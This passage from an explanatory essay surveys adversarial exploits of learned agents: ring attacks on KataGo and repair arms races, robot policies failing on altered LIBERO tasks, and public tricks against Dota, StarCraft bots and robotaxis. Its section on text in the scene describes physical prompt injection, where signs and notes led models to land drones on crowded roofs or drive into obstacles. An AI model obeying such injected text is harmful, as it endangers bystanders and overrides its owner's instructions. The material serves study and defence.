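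Wu added positions from both of the new attacks to the training games. The earlier ring attacker then won 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker won 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with a new attacker that builds a bigger ring and won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. In each repair, 18% of the training games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo learned quickly and, with enough search, nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The repaired program was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66%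 of games to the original KataGo, though it remained superhuman.

As an independent check, the researchers trained two more attackers outside the arms race. Both won more than 80% of games at 512 visits but no more than about 5% at 4,096, and both again captured rings. KataGo's developer made the same point about the first of the two in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the experiments.

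The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program won two of three games against professionals.

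The transformer had the same weakness. The original ring attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games, and a retrained version won 78%, even though the program was searching 65,536 positions per move. The attacker's 467% share of computation in the table greatly overstates what retraining required, because most of it had gone into earlier training against KataGo. Retraining took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program's entire training.

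In one position that Black should win, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. So convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that faces only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings work, but they did not test this by training a program another way.

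### What kind of failure it is

The ring attack seems at first to work because KataGo was unfamiliar with rings. They are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had little training on them, and training on a small number of examples was enough for it to defeat the original attacker.

The later results don't fit this description well. After nine rounds of repair, KataGo had played many thousands of games against ring attackers, but it still misjudged rings with a slightly different group inside. A human who has learned to defend against one version, usually by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured, can defend against the others because they are all the same trick. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, even though its training included many rings.

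The attack also resembles a perception exploit, because KataGo incorrectly evaluates how safe its group is. However, nothing on the board is hidden, and the input shows every stone in the right place. It may not be meaningful to ask whether the network fails at perceiving the ring or at evaluating it, since it has no clear boundary between the two.

### Whether repair is working

The repairs to KataGo never closed the original hole. Nearly all the reliable attacks use rings, as do all the ones that still work when KataGo searches deeply. The gift attack was new, but its win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. There is therefore some hope that teaching KataGo the general idea of a ring would remove most of the problem at once.

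On a more optimistic reading, each repair makes the next attack require more computation, until exploiting the program is no longer practical. Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker improved much more slowly against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They roughly guessed that it would need about 10,000 processor-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits, nearly 40% of the computation used to train that network. Tseng's team also reported that new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

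But the computation needed for a successful attack has not risen steadily. The attacker with the bigger ring started from the same retrained attacker and needed only 293 more processor-days to win 75% of games against the May 2024 network, which had received almost five times as much training on attack positions. The researchers think the previous attacker took longer partly because it happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. If luck matters that much, the fact that one attack needed a lot of computation is weak evidence that the next one will.

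Repairs have not reliably stopped humans either. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the later ring attacks against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 512 visits. With the bigger ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt when KataGo used 4,096 visits. He could perform the gift attack only when KataGo did almost no search.

The arms race is more encouraging. All nine repairs together took 282 processor-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Blocking a known attack takes relatively little computation, and the harder part is finding enough different attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate them. *GPT-Red* (2026) offers some support for this approach in language models. It found that training against automated attackers steadily improved a model's resistance on separate tests,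 although the attackers tended to settle on a narrow range of strategies.

On the evidence up to May 2024, a small research team could still exploit KataGo, and sometimes one skilled player could too. Repairs had made this harder, especially when the program searched deeply. Those repairs were fairly modest, so a much larger effort to repair it might still succeed.

KataGo's networks have changed since then. In April 2026 its website announced that a large new network from outside contributors was joining its self-play, and by September KataGo was training transformer networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack on any of these. The new design alone gives little reason for confidence, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to ring attacks. They also cite a hybrid of the old and new designs that resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable. But their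 transformer had not trained on attack positions and was much weaker than KataGo.

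## Experiments with agents that act on images and text

KataGo receives the exact position of every stone on the board. An agent that operates a computer or moves a robot arm has to work out what is in front of it from images and what it is supposed to do from text. What it infers about the situation can be wrong or out of date, and people can put things in view to mislead it.

Two kinds of agent act on images and text. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so it can play a game or use a computer by receiving screenshots and responding with button presses or clicks. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

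### How these agents build their picture

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained a small vision-language model to play Pac-Man and divided such an agent's work into perception, memory and decision. Without the optional helper program that suggests routes, their scheme is

$$z_t = V(o_t), \qquad m_t = U(m_{t-1}, z_t, e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, such as a screenshot. $V$ turns it into a reading of the scene, $z_t$, which might list where the walls and ghosts are. $U$ combines that reading with the previous memory, $m_{t-1}$, and any feedback from the game, $e_t$. The policy $\pi$ then chooses the action $a_t$.

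Each memory is built on the one before, so a single misread screenshot can affect decisions much later. The scheme is better for classifying errors than for locating them, because in many agents one network does all three jobs.

An agent playing a long game needs a good deal of extra software to manage its memory. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness (the program around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools) with which Google's Gemini played Pokémon Blue. The model received a screenshot along with some values from the game's own memory. Every 100 turns the harness replaced the recent history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. If a summary wrongly listed a door as locked, the model no longer had the screenshot that could have corrected the error.

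Many robot policies have little or no memory. Their input is the current view from a fixed camera, often a second view from a camera on the robot's wrist, the arm's position and the instruction. They output the next short series of movements. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

### Robots that reach for missing objects

Researchers often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many policies succeed more than 95% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes, so a robot could score well by repeating what it memorised.

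*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing about the tasks at a time and compared each policy's score with its score on the unchanged tasks. Three of the ten policies show the range of results.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another position | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
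| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy, seemed to handle reworded instructions well because it was ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, and success dropped almost to zero because the robot still tended to go for the original object.

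When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the table, the robot still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on air. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers moved the target object, two policies failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and the newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

A scripted guard who searches the player's last known position looks much like this robot on video, but the guard is following a record that a programmer told the game to keep. The robot has no such record, and its camera correctly shows an empty table. Its training linked this kind of scene to this movement and did little to make it check that the bottle was there. This is an unfamiliar-situation failure, and anyone able to move a bottle could cause it.

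The policies do use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every view, success fell nearly to zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts with the wrist camera alone.

More varied training helped with some of these failures. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position. A lack of variety in training seems to explain the camera problem better than the starting-position problem, at least for this policy.

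Robot policies from late 2026 do much better on these tests, though not on all of them. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks overall and 96.2% of those with a changed starting position, but only 60.9% of those with a moved camera. Another policy, which *RoboSeed* (2026) tested without extra training, succeeded in 80% of tasks overall, but only 60.8% of those with a changed starting position and 65.7% of those with a moved camera.

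Agents still handle a changed task worse than a changed view. The policy in *Beyond Which* (2026) succeeded 98.9% of the time on ordinary LIBERO, 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. LIBERO-Plus mostly alters what the robot sees, while LIBERO-PRO also alters where the objects are and what the robot has to do with them.

The closest match to Skyrim's bucket is a test in which something blocks part of the camera's view. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies through 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, 93,800 runs in all, and matched each disturbed run to a clean one with the same task and random seed. The policies succeeded in 79 to 97% of clean runs and 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. A blocked view was the worst disturbance, leaving the policies with an average of only a third of their normal success rate, compared with 78% when the researchers added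 an irrelevant object to the scene. Someone could exploit this weakness by blocking the camera's view deliberately.

Other weaknesses were specific to particular policies, so an exploit that defeats one may have little effect on another. Even the mildest version of adding distracting text to the instruction cut the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and one other policy almost to zero, while the other five kept most of their success. This is odd, because Fei and colleagues had found that OpenVLA-OFT made little use of its instruction on some tasks. Perhaps words that the policy does not use can still disrupt it, just as a bystander's position made Lim and Soh's box-carrying robot freeze.

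### Errors of sight, navigation and memory in games

Video games make it easier to find which step went wrong, because researchers can stop the game and ask the model what it sees. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had vision-language models play 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per setting and an agent pressing random buttons as a baseline. The game paused while a model thought, so slowness did not count against it.

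To separate the errors, they also wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about frames from real runs, covering what was on the screen, how it was moving and what to do next. They asked each model each question five times.

| Model, at its low reasoning setting | What is there | How it moves | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 65% | 65% |

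More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on motion dropped to 60% at its high reasoning setting. Small networks, each trained by reinforcement learning for a single game, beat all the language models in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could compare them. But the language models are all older than GPT-6, so their scores are not a guide to the best current models.

Some errors about position came from earlier frames that were still in the prompt. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the chicken's right when it had already passed to the left. Earlier frames showed the car on the right. Fu and colleagues collected errors about position and asked the model again. It repeated the error in 39.3% of cases when given the full history, but in only 10.7% when given just the current frame.

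That makes state manipulation possible, since a player who controls what the agent saw a second ago can influence its current estimate of where things are. Thief's guards also act on old sightings, but their designers chose how quickly a sighting expires.

Long histories can also trap an agent in a loop. When the prompt contained the whole game so far, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of Breakout runs. This fell to 0.7% when the prompt instead contained a short selection of recent and important events. Pac-Man's Clyde loops because two written rules keep sending him back and forth, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had no rule that made it stand still and seems to have continued the pattern already in its prompt.

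Navigation errors appear more often in three-dimensional games. The agents in *PokeGym* (2026) mistook open space beyond a barrier for a route they could take, and kept returning to doors and signs irrelevant to their task. This corresponds to a pathing exploit. A scripted character with an accurate navigation mesh would not try to walk through the barrier, but an agent that works from images has to judge from them where it can go.

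Public attempts by Anthropic's Claude models to finish Pokémon Red provide a much longer but uncontrolled record. According to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, a retrospective by people who followed the runs, Claude Opus 4.5 needed 29,000 reasoning steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and then more than 50,000 to get through it. Opus 4.5 usually failed to notice the key card it needed, which was lying on the floor, and when it did notice the card, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character.

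A later building took 112,000 steps. The model could not keep track of which switches opened which barriers, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. This resembles state manipulation, except that the agent itself introduced the errors. An agent can also wrongly assume it has reached a goal. *Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for large 3D games, reports that its agent sometimes did this and calls the error "premature completion".

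Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps, then spent months on puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. The retrospective attributes this to poor vision. A commenter disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 could describe the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. The failure could therefore have been in vision, reasoning or memory, and viewers who had watched for months and could read the model's reasoning still disagreed about which.

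Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, which the retrospective attributes mostly to better vision. But the developer had also added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and the model had thrown away an item that earlier versions used to escape from caves, which they did even though leaving reset the puzzles. All the models had also been trained on internet walkthroughs of the game.

Anthropic's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* describes how Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. It had no maps or information from the game's memory, so its success is harder to attribute to helpful software. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with those aids. Visual errors therefore seem to have decreased a great deal. Memory for places has improved less, at least in robotics. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that newer models could steer robots through simple spaces with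 ready-made controllers, but still failed when they needed a stable memory of the space or had to work out where they were.

### Text in the scene as a command

A scripted guard cannot read. In Thief, for example, a guard's vision test returns only how well he can see a target, so a sign telling him to go home could at most block his view.

Some scripted game characters follow instructions built into the scene. In Wolfenstein 3D, guards turn when they step on patrol tiles, but only the level designer can place those tiles. A vision-language model can also follow instructions it finds in a scene, but anyone who can add text or images to the scene can put them there.

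Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model's output as

$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

The function $f_v$ encodes the image $I$, $f_t$ encodes the owner's written instruction $p$, and the language model $f_l$ combines the two. Both encodings are lists of numbers in the same internal space. If the image contains a sentence, its meaning can reach $f_l$ along with the instruction's. The formula doesn't give the owner's words more authority, so the model has to learn from training which words to follow.

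Burbano and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the wording and appearance of misleading signs, then tested them on simulated drones, driving software and a small robotic car. In one task, GPT-4o had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for a drone's emergency landing. It never chose the crowded roof when there was no sign, but did so in about 6% of trials with a sign from an earlier method and about 73% with one of the new signs. The new signs worked almost as well on images that the search had not used.

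In the car test, the researchers parked a second vehicle in the car's path. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to drive on in 4% of trials without a sign, 88% with a sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. The model's written reasoning included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as a reason to proceed. Because the model had identified the scene correctly, this was state manipulation, in which the sign replaced the agent's immediate goal. In another test, a sign made a drone mistake a civilian car for a police car. This was a perception exploit, because the sign changed the drone's reading of the scene but not its goal.

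Simple signs often failed to change an agent's behaviour. In one driving scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it proceeded when the same words appeared in different colours. Finding a sign that worked took a search, as did finding a way to beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

In the car experiment, however, the researchers removed the sign altogether in the trials without an attack, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the sign's message from the effect of its presence.

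In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets. They placed one of 20 misleading notes or, as a control, a harmless greeting in the same spot, and asked a model which item to put where. Over 5,670 trials, including the controls, the notes achieved their purpose 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

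They also checked whether each model's written explanation mentioned the note. A model that obeyed nearly always mentioned it, but many explanations mentioned the note and rejected it. Noticing text and obeying it are therefore partly separate weaknesses. (The check looked for certain keywords, so it could miss an influence that the model left out of its explanation.)

Three simple defences all reduced the attacks substantially: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it to check its plan in a second call, and masking any text before the model saw the image. But preventing a robot from reading notes also prevents it from reading labels, a trade-off much like the one Bethesda faced with the bucket.

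Computer-using agents face a similar problem on web pages. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added misleading pop-ups to two standard tests in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their success at the tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help, although a similar warning did help with the notes on the table. The difference could come from the models, the setting or the wording of the warning.

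GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the agents of 2024 are well behind current models, and none of the three studies tested a model from the second half of 2026. The studies show that text in a scene can take over an agent, but they don't measure how often this would happen today.

### Whether reasoning gets agents out of trouble

Broad training may well make these agents less brittle than scripted characters. A scripted guard with no route to a player on a table will run back and forth until something changes. An agent that can reason might notice that it isn't getting any closer and fetch a ladder.

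The best evidence for this comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They used reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations, to train a general vision-language model to control a simulated arm. Before each move, the model receives camera images, reasons in words and outputs the next gripper position. It also receives a record of its earlier moves, so it can detect a failed grasp. They compared its results with those from earlier tests of π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

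| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

π0.5 is better as long as the movement it learned is still the right one, and it also kept its lead when the researchers reworded the instruction or restyled the objects. When the robot has to do something else, π0.5 mostly carries on as before, while the reasoning model usually does what the new instruction asks. With much shorter reasoning, the model's score on the unchanged tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%, so the reasoning clearly matters. The final version, after further training in a second simulator, also succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, where the original model had failed every time.

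Tang and colleagues gave the same controls to two of OpenAI's models from the second half of 2026. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of the unchanged LIBERO tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. At medium settings, both fell to just under 50%. These results are impressive for general models, but because the tasks were unchanged, they do not show how well either model performs when someone moves the camera or hides the bottle.

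Reasoning also delays each move by about 4.3 seconds in Tang and colleagues' model, and occasionally by more than half a minute, even on very fast hardware. That delay is fine for stacking bowls but would be a serious handicap for a guard.

The Pokémon runs support the optimistic case too. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.5 at noticing that an approach was failing and trying another. The soldiers in F.E.A.R. could also change plans, but only by choosing among actions that programmers had listed, whereas Opus 4.7 could make up its own plans. These were not always good. It sometimes abandoned caves it could have finished, and it once left a dark tunnel to fetch a lighting ability, which it did not need because its harness already marked where it could walk.

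Within a session, an agent can learn from a mistake only through its prompt or its notes, and if the notes are wrong, reasoning can make matters worse. *on getting unstuck* reports that when Opus 4.7 was asked about the times it got stuck in Pokémon, it said the common theme was that it had written down something false and then acted as though it were true. A model's account of its own failures is weak evidence, but this one fits the record of the mansion with the switches.

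A robot that can follow new instructions may also follow misleading ones, while a robot that ignores its instruction and repeats a memorised movement will probably ignore a misleading note as well. Tang and colleagues' robot does follow new instructions, and in one demonstration it chose the right chemical to test whether a solution was alkaline. A high score on LIBERO-PRO would not show whether the robot would also obey a note that a stranger had left on the bench, because coping with a bottle in the wrong place is a different skill from knowing whose instructions to follow.

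## Reports of people beating learned agents in public

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or their programs chose the attacks. When a company lets the public play against an agent, anyone can choose them. OpenAI deliberately did so in August 2017 at The International, the annual championship of the video game Dota 2.

### A bot that had never met an early wand

In a full game of Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling a hero, try to destroy each other's base. Each base sends out waves of creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march along fixed lanes and attack the towers in their way. OpenAI's bot played the one-on-one version, in which a player usually wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. It had learned mainly through self-play, and in the week of the championship it beat one leading professional 10–0 and another 6–0.

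OpenAI also invited players at the event to beat the bot any way they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) sorts the tricks that worked into three kinds.

The oddest exploit was creep pulling. The player runs past the bot's outer towers to where the bot's creeps appear and gets each new wave to give chase as soon as it arrives. Eventually dozens of creeps are following the player's hero around the map instead of marching down the lane. The player's own creeps then meet much less resistance, reach the bot's tower and slowly wear it down.

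This trick worked partly because the creeps are scripted and can be lured away, which is an ordinary pathing exploit. Players brought Lord Kazzak to Stormwind the same way before Blizzard limited how far he would chase them. The trick also worked because the learned bot found no answer to it. The bot had trained against copies of itself, and presumably none of them had ever lured its creeps away.

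Another trick was to buy an orb of venom and a wind lace, which gave the player a large speed advantage at the start. The player could use it to kill the bot early and then needed only one more kill to win. The last method was closer to playing well than to exploiting a weakness. The player had to hit the bot with three to five blasts in quick succession before either hero had gained a level. The people who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, on a scale where 58% of players are below 3,000.

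OpenAI also mentions a failed attempt to distract the bot with a courier, the animal that delivers a hero's purchases. It doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games the players won, so creep pulling may have worked nearly every time or only for a few people.

The bot's best-documented weakness had emerged earlier that week, when a professional known as Pajkatt beat it in a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand can heal its owner during a fight. In training, the bots had chosen from a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved, none of which included an early wand. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never fought anyone with that item at that stage. Pajkatt baited it into attacking, then healed himself with the wand.

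OpenAI fixed the problem by adding his set of items to the list and continuing to train the bot. By Thursday the bot was casting its blasts from places where the opponent could not see them, which stops the opponent's wand from gaining a charge. OpenAI's staff had not known about this rule until a professional pointed it out. The fix seems much more complete than KataGo's, although nobody published a test of the bot against other unusual purchases.

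In the same week, self-play also found an exploit without any humans. On Wednesday the bot began losing a lot of health at the start of each game. The developers considered reverting to an older version, then noticed that the bot was baiting its copies, which attacked too eagerly when it looked weak. With more self-play, the copies learned to resist. Self-play found and fixed this weakness because the bot's own style of play led to it, while nothing in that style led to creep pulling.

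### Forty-two losses

OpenAI next trained OpenAI Five, a team of five bots, to play the full game. The conditions changed from match to match, so the results are hard to compare.

| Opponent | Conditions | Result for Five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human team, August 2018, first two games | Five chose its own heroes; every hero had a courier | Won both |
| The same team, third game | The audience chose Five's heroes | Lost |
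| Two professional teams, August 2018 | A third party chose the heroes; one courier per team | Lost both |
| World champions, April 2019 | 17 of the game's 117 heroes available | Won both |
| The public, April 2019 | 17 heroes available | Won 7,215, lost 42 |

In the early matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, and the steady supply of healing items they delivered let Five attack almost without pause. OpenAI switched to the normal rule, a single courier that can be killed, shortly before Five's two losses to professionals. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) denies that the change caused the defeats, but two games are too few to tell whether it did.

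Five may have lost the game with the audience's heroes because the heroes were bad, not because of an exploit. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience deliberately picked a bad combination, and Five lost after about 36 minutes. Five's network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and the estimate reached only 17% at one promising moment. KataGo's estimate, by contrast, stayed above 99% while its ring was dying. A good human team might well have lost with the same heroes, but nobody played that game for comparison.

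The public event, called Arena, was a much better test. In announcing it, OpenAI (2019) admitted that the one-on-one bot had been exploitable and that nobody knew how exploitable Five was. Over four days, 3,193 teams tried to beat Five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 29 of them won a game. The first win came after 459 games and more than six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

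Five's win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before play had started. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. People mostly quit when they are losing, so excluding all the abandoned games probably understates Five's strength.

It matters more who won the 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten of them and that three other teams each won three in a row. If every team had a 1% chance in every game, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row would be

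$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

Even a team that won half its games would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 ten-game runs. A team has to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of ten straight wins, so these players had evidently found a repeatable way to win.

ONE Esports describes how a team beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2 by split-pushing, a strategy in which players spread out over the lanes to attack buildings and avoid group fights. The team killed Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. The players made their heroes invisible to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the main structure of Five's base was exposed, they destroyed it before Five came back to defend it.

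Berner and colleagues write that Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing kept it out of the fights it handled best. Players also used invisibility to exploit Five's perception. Human players can't see invisible heroes either, but experienced players know how to guess where they are and reveal them.

The parts of Five that were not learned may have been partly to blame. Programmers had scripted the order in which it bought items and the behavior of its courier. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not change, but he said Five could still learn to handle invisibility.

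Brockman also said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots written by hand. The evidence mostly supports him. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord throughout the event and catalogued the weaknesses they found, yet Five kept winning about 99% of its games. So the successful strategy was either slow to spread or too hard for most teams to carry out. Ten wins in a row against Five still show that a weakness existed, which an average over thousands of mostly outmatched teams would hide. Players also had only four days to search for weaknesses, and OpenAI retired Five as a competitor afterwards.

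### An army that kept turning round

In StarCraft II, players manage an economy and an army at the same time. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa, winning all five games against each. MaNa then beat a new version in a live exhibition game in January 2019.

The Escapist explains how MaNa beat AlphaStar. AlphaStar had the larger army and was marching it towards MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar's whole army turned back. When it arrived, MaNa flew his units out of reach, and when it set off again, he brought them back. He repeated this until he had built an army strong enough to win. AlphaStar could have left a few units at home, or ignored the raid and finished its attack.

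This was state manipulation, because MaNa was choosing the army's target. Raiders in World of Warcraft had kept the boss Broodlord running between two floors in much the same way.

Why AlphaStar lost to MaNa is less clear than how he beat it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the losing version as a prototype with only seven days of training. This version also had to move a camera around the map, as humans do, whereas earlier versions could see everything that wasn't hidden from them at once. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations: trouble with the camera, too little training, and a flaw that had been there all along until MaNa found it. He favours the first two. In DeepMind's internal contests, agents with about seven days of training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

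However, he finds similar faults in later games on StarCraft's public ranking system, where players believed they had met AlphaStar. Their opponent blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that were failing. The recurrence of these faults makes the third explanation harder to dismiss.

By October 2019 AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It played anonymously, so most opponents did not know they were playing a program and had no reason to try anything strange. The ranking is good evidence of AlphaStar's strength at ordinary StarCraft, but it is less informative than Arena about how the program would fare against people looking for its weaknesses.

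### Marines in a box

The story of the Marines and the cardboard box is well known among people who write about brittle AI, but it is second-hand. Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told it to Paul Scharre, who put it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from the book.

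DARPA was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, the developers challenged eight of them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and one held up the branches of a fir tree.

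If the story is right, the box and the somersaults worked for different reasons. The box hid the person's body from the camera, much as the bucket on a Skyrim shopkeeper's head hides the thief, so the detector received little except images of a moving box. The somersaulting Marines were in full view, but the training data consisted of people walking, which makes their case an unfamiliar-situation failure.

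The story omits whether the detector could still spot a Marine who simply walked up to it that day, and without that comparison it isn't an experiment. If the detector had missed him too, the disguises would have been unnecessary. Dull attempts that failed would also have been less likely to make it into the story. Scharre warned in 2023 that the test was no guide to what such systems could do by then, and almost four more years have passed since.

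### Cones on the hood

In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A car stays frozen until someone removes the cone. The group demonstrated the method in a TikTok video, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (Urban@UW, 2023) reports that the group had done this dozens of times by September.

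Mission Local, whose reporter joined the group one night, explains that the cars take cones as a sign of an emergency. A car can steer around a cone in the road, but a cone on the hood moves with the car. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes in one place that the software treats cones as no-go zones, which would make the cone a false signal, and in another that cones obstruct the cameras, which other objects could also do. Nobody outside the companies can easily find out which explanation is right, or whether a learned network or a written rule makes the car stop.

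The designers may also have intended the car to stop, because stopping is usually the safest response for a car that can't interpret its surroundings. If so, the protesters were using a sensible precaution against the car's owner, whereas a human driver would have got out and removed the cone.

Making the cars give less weight to cones would be risky, because they might then drive into closed lanes. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all of them by the end of June. The filing does not connect the fault with pranks.

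People have kept using cones against Waymo. In 2025, Santa Monica residents kept awake by noise from two charging stations blocked the cars' way in with cones, parked vehicles and their own bodies. They called this "stacking the Waymos", according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*. Much of this would have stopped a human driver too, so it reveals little about the software.

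The latest case comes from Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. Police believe that one man has thrown eggs at its cars about 30 times since then, after blocking them with his Toyota and traffic cones. The police count doesn't show how often the trick works, because it includes only the eggings and leaves out any attempts in which the car got away. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* adds that Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Over roughly twelve weeks it would have covered 48 million miles, or 1.6 million for each egging, but this figure mainly reflects how few people in America try to egg robotaxis.

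Humour influences which cases people publicise as well as which ones editors choose to report. The San Francisco organisers picked the cone trick partly for its publicity value. One of them told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that they had thought a cone on a driverless car was "a funny image that could captivate people". Someone who found a duller way to stop a robotaxi, or who wanted to rob the passenger, would have had less reason to post it on TikTok.

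### Taking the player's word for it

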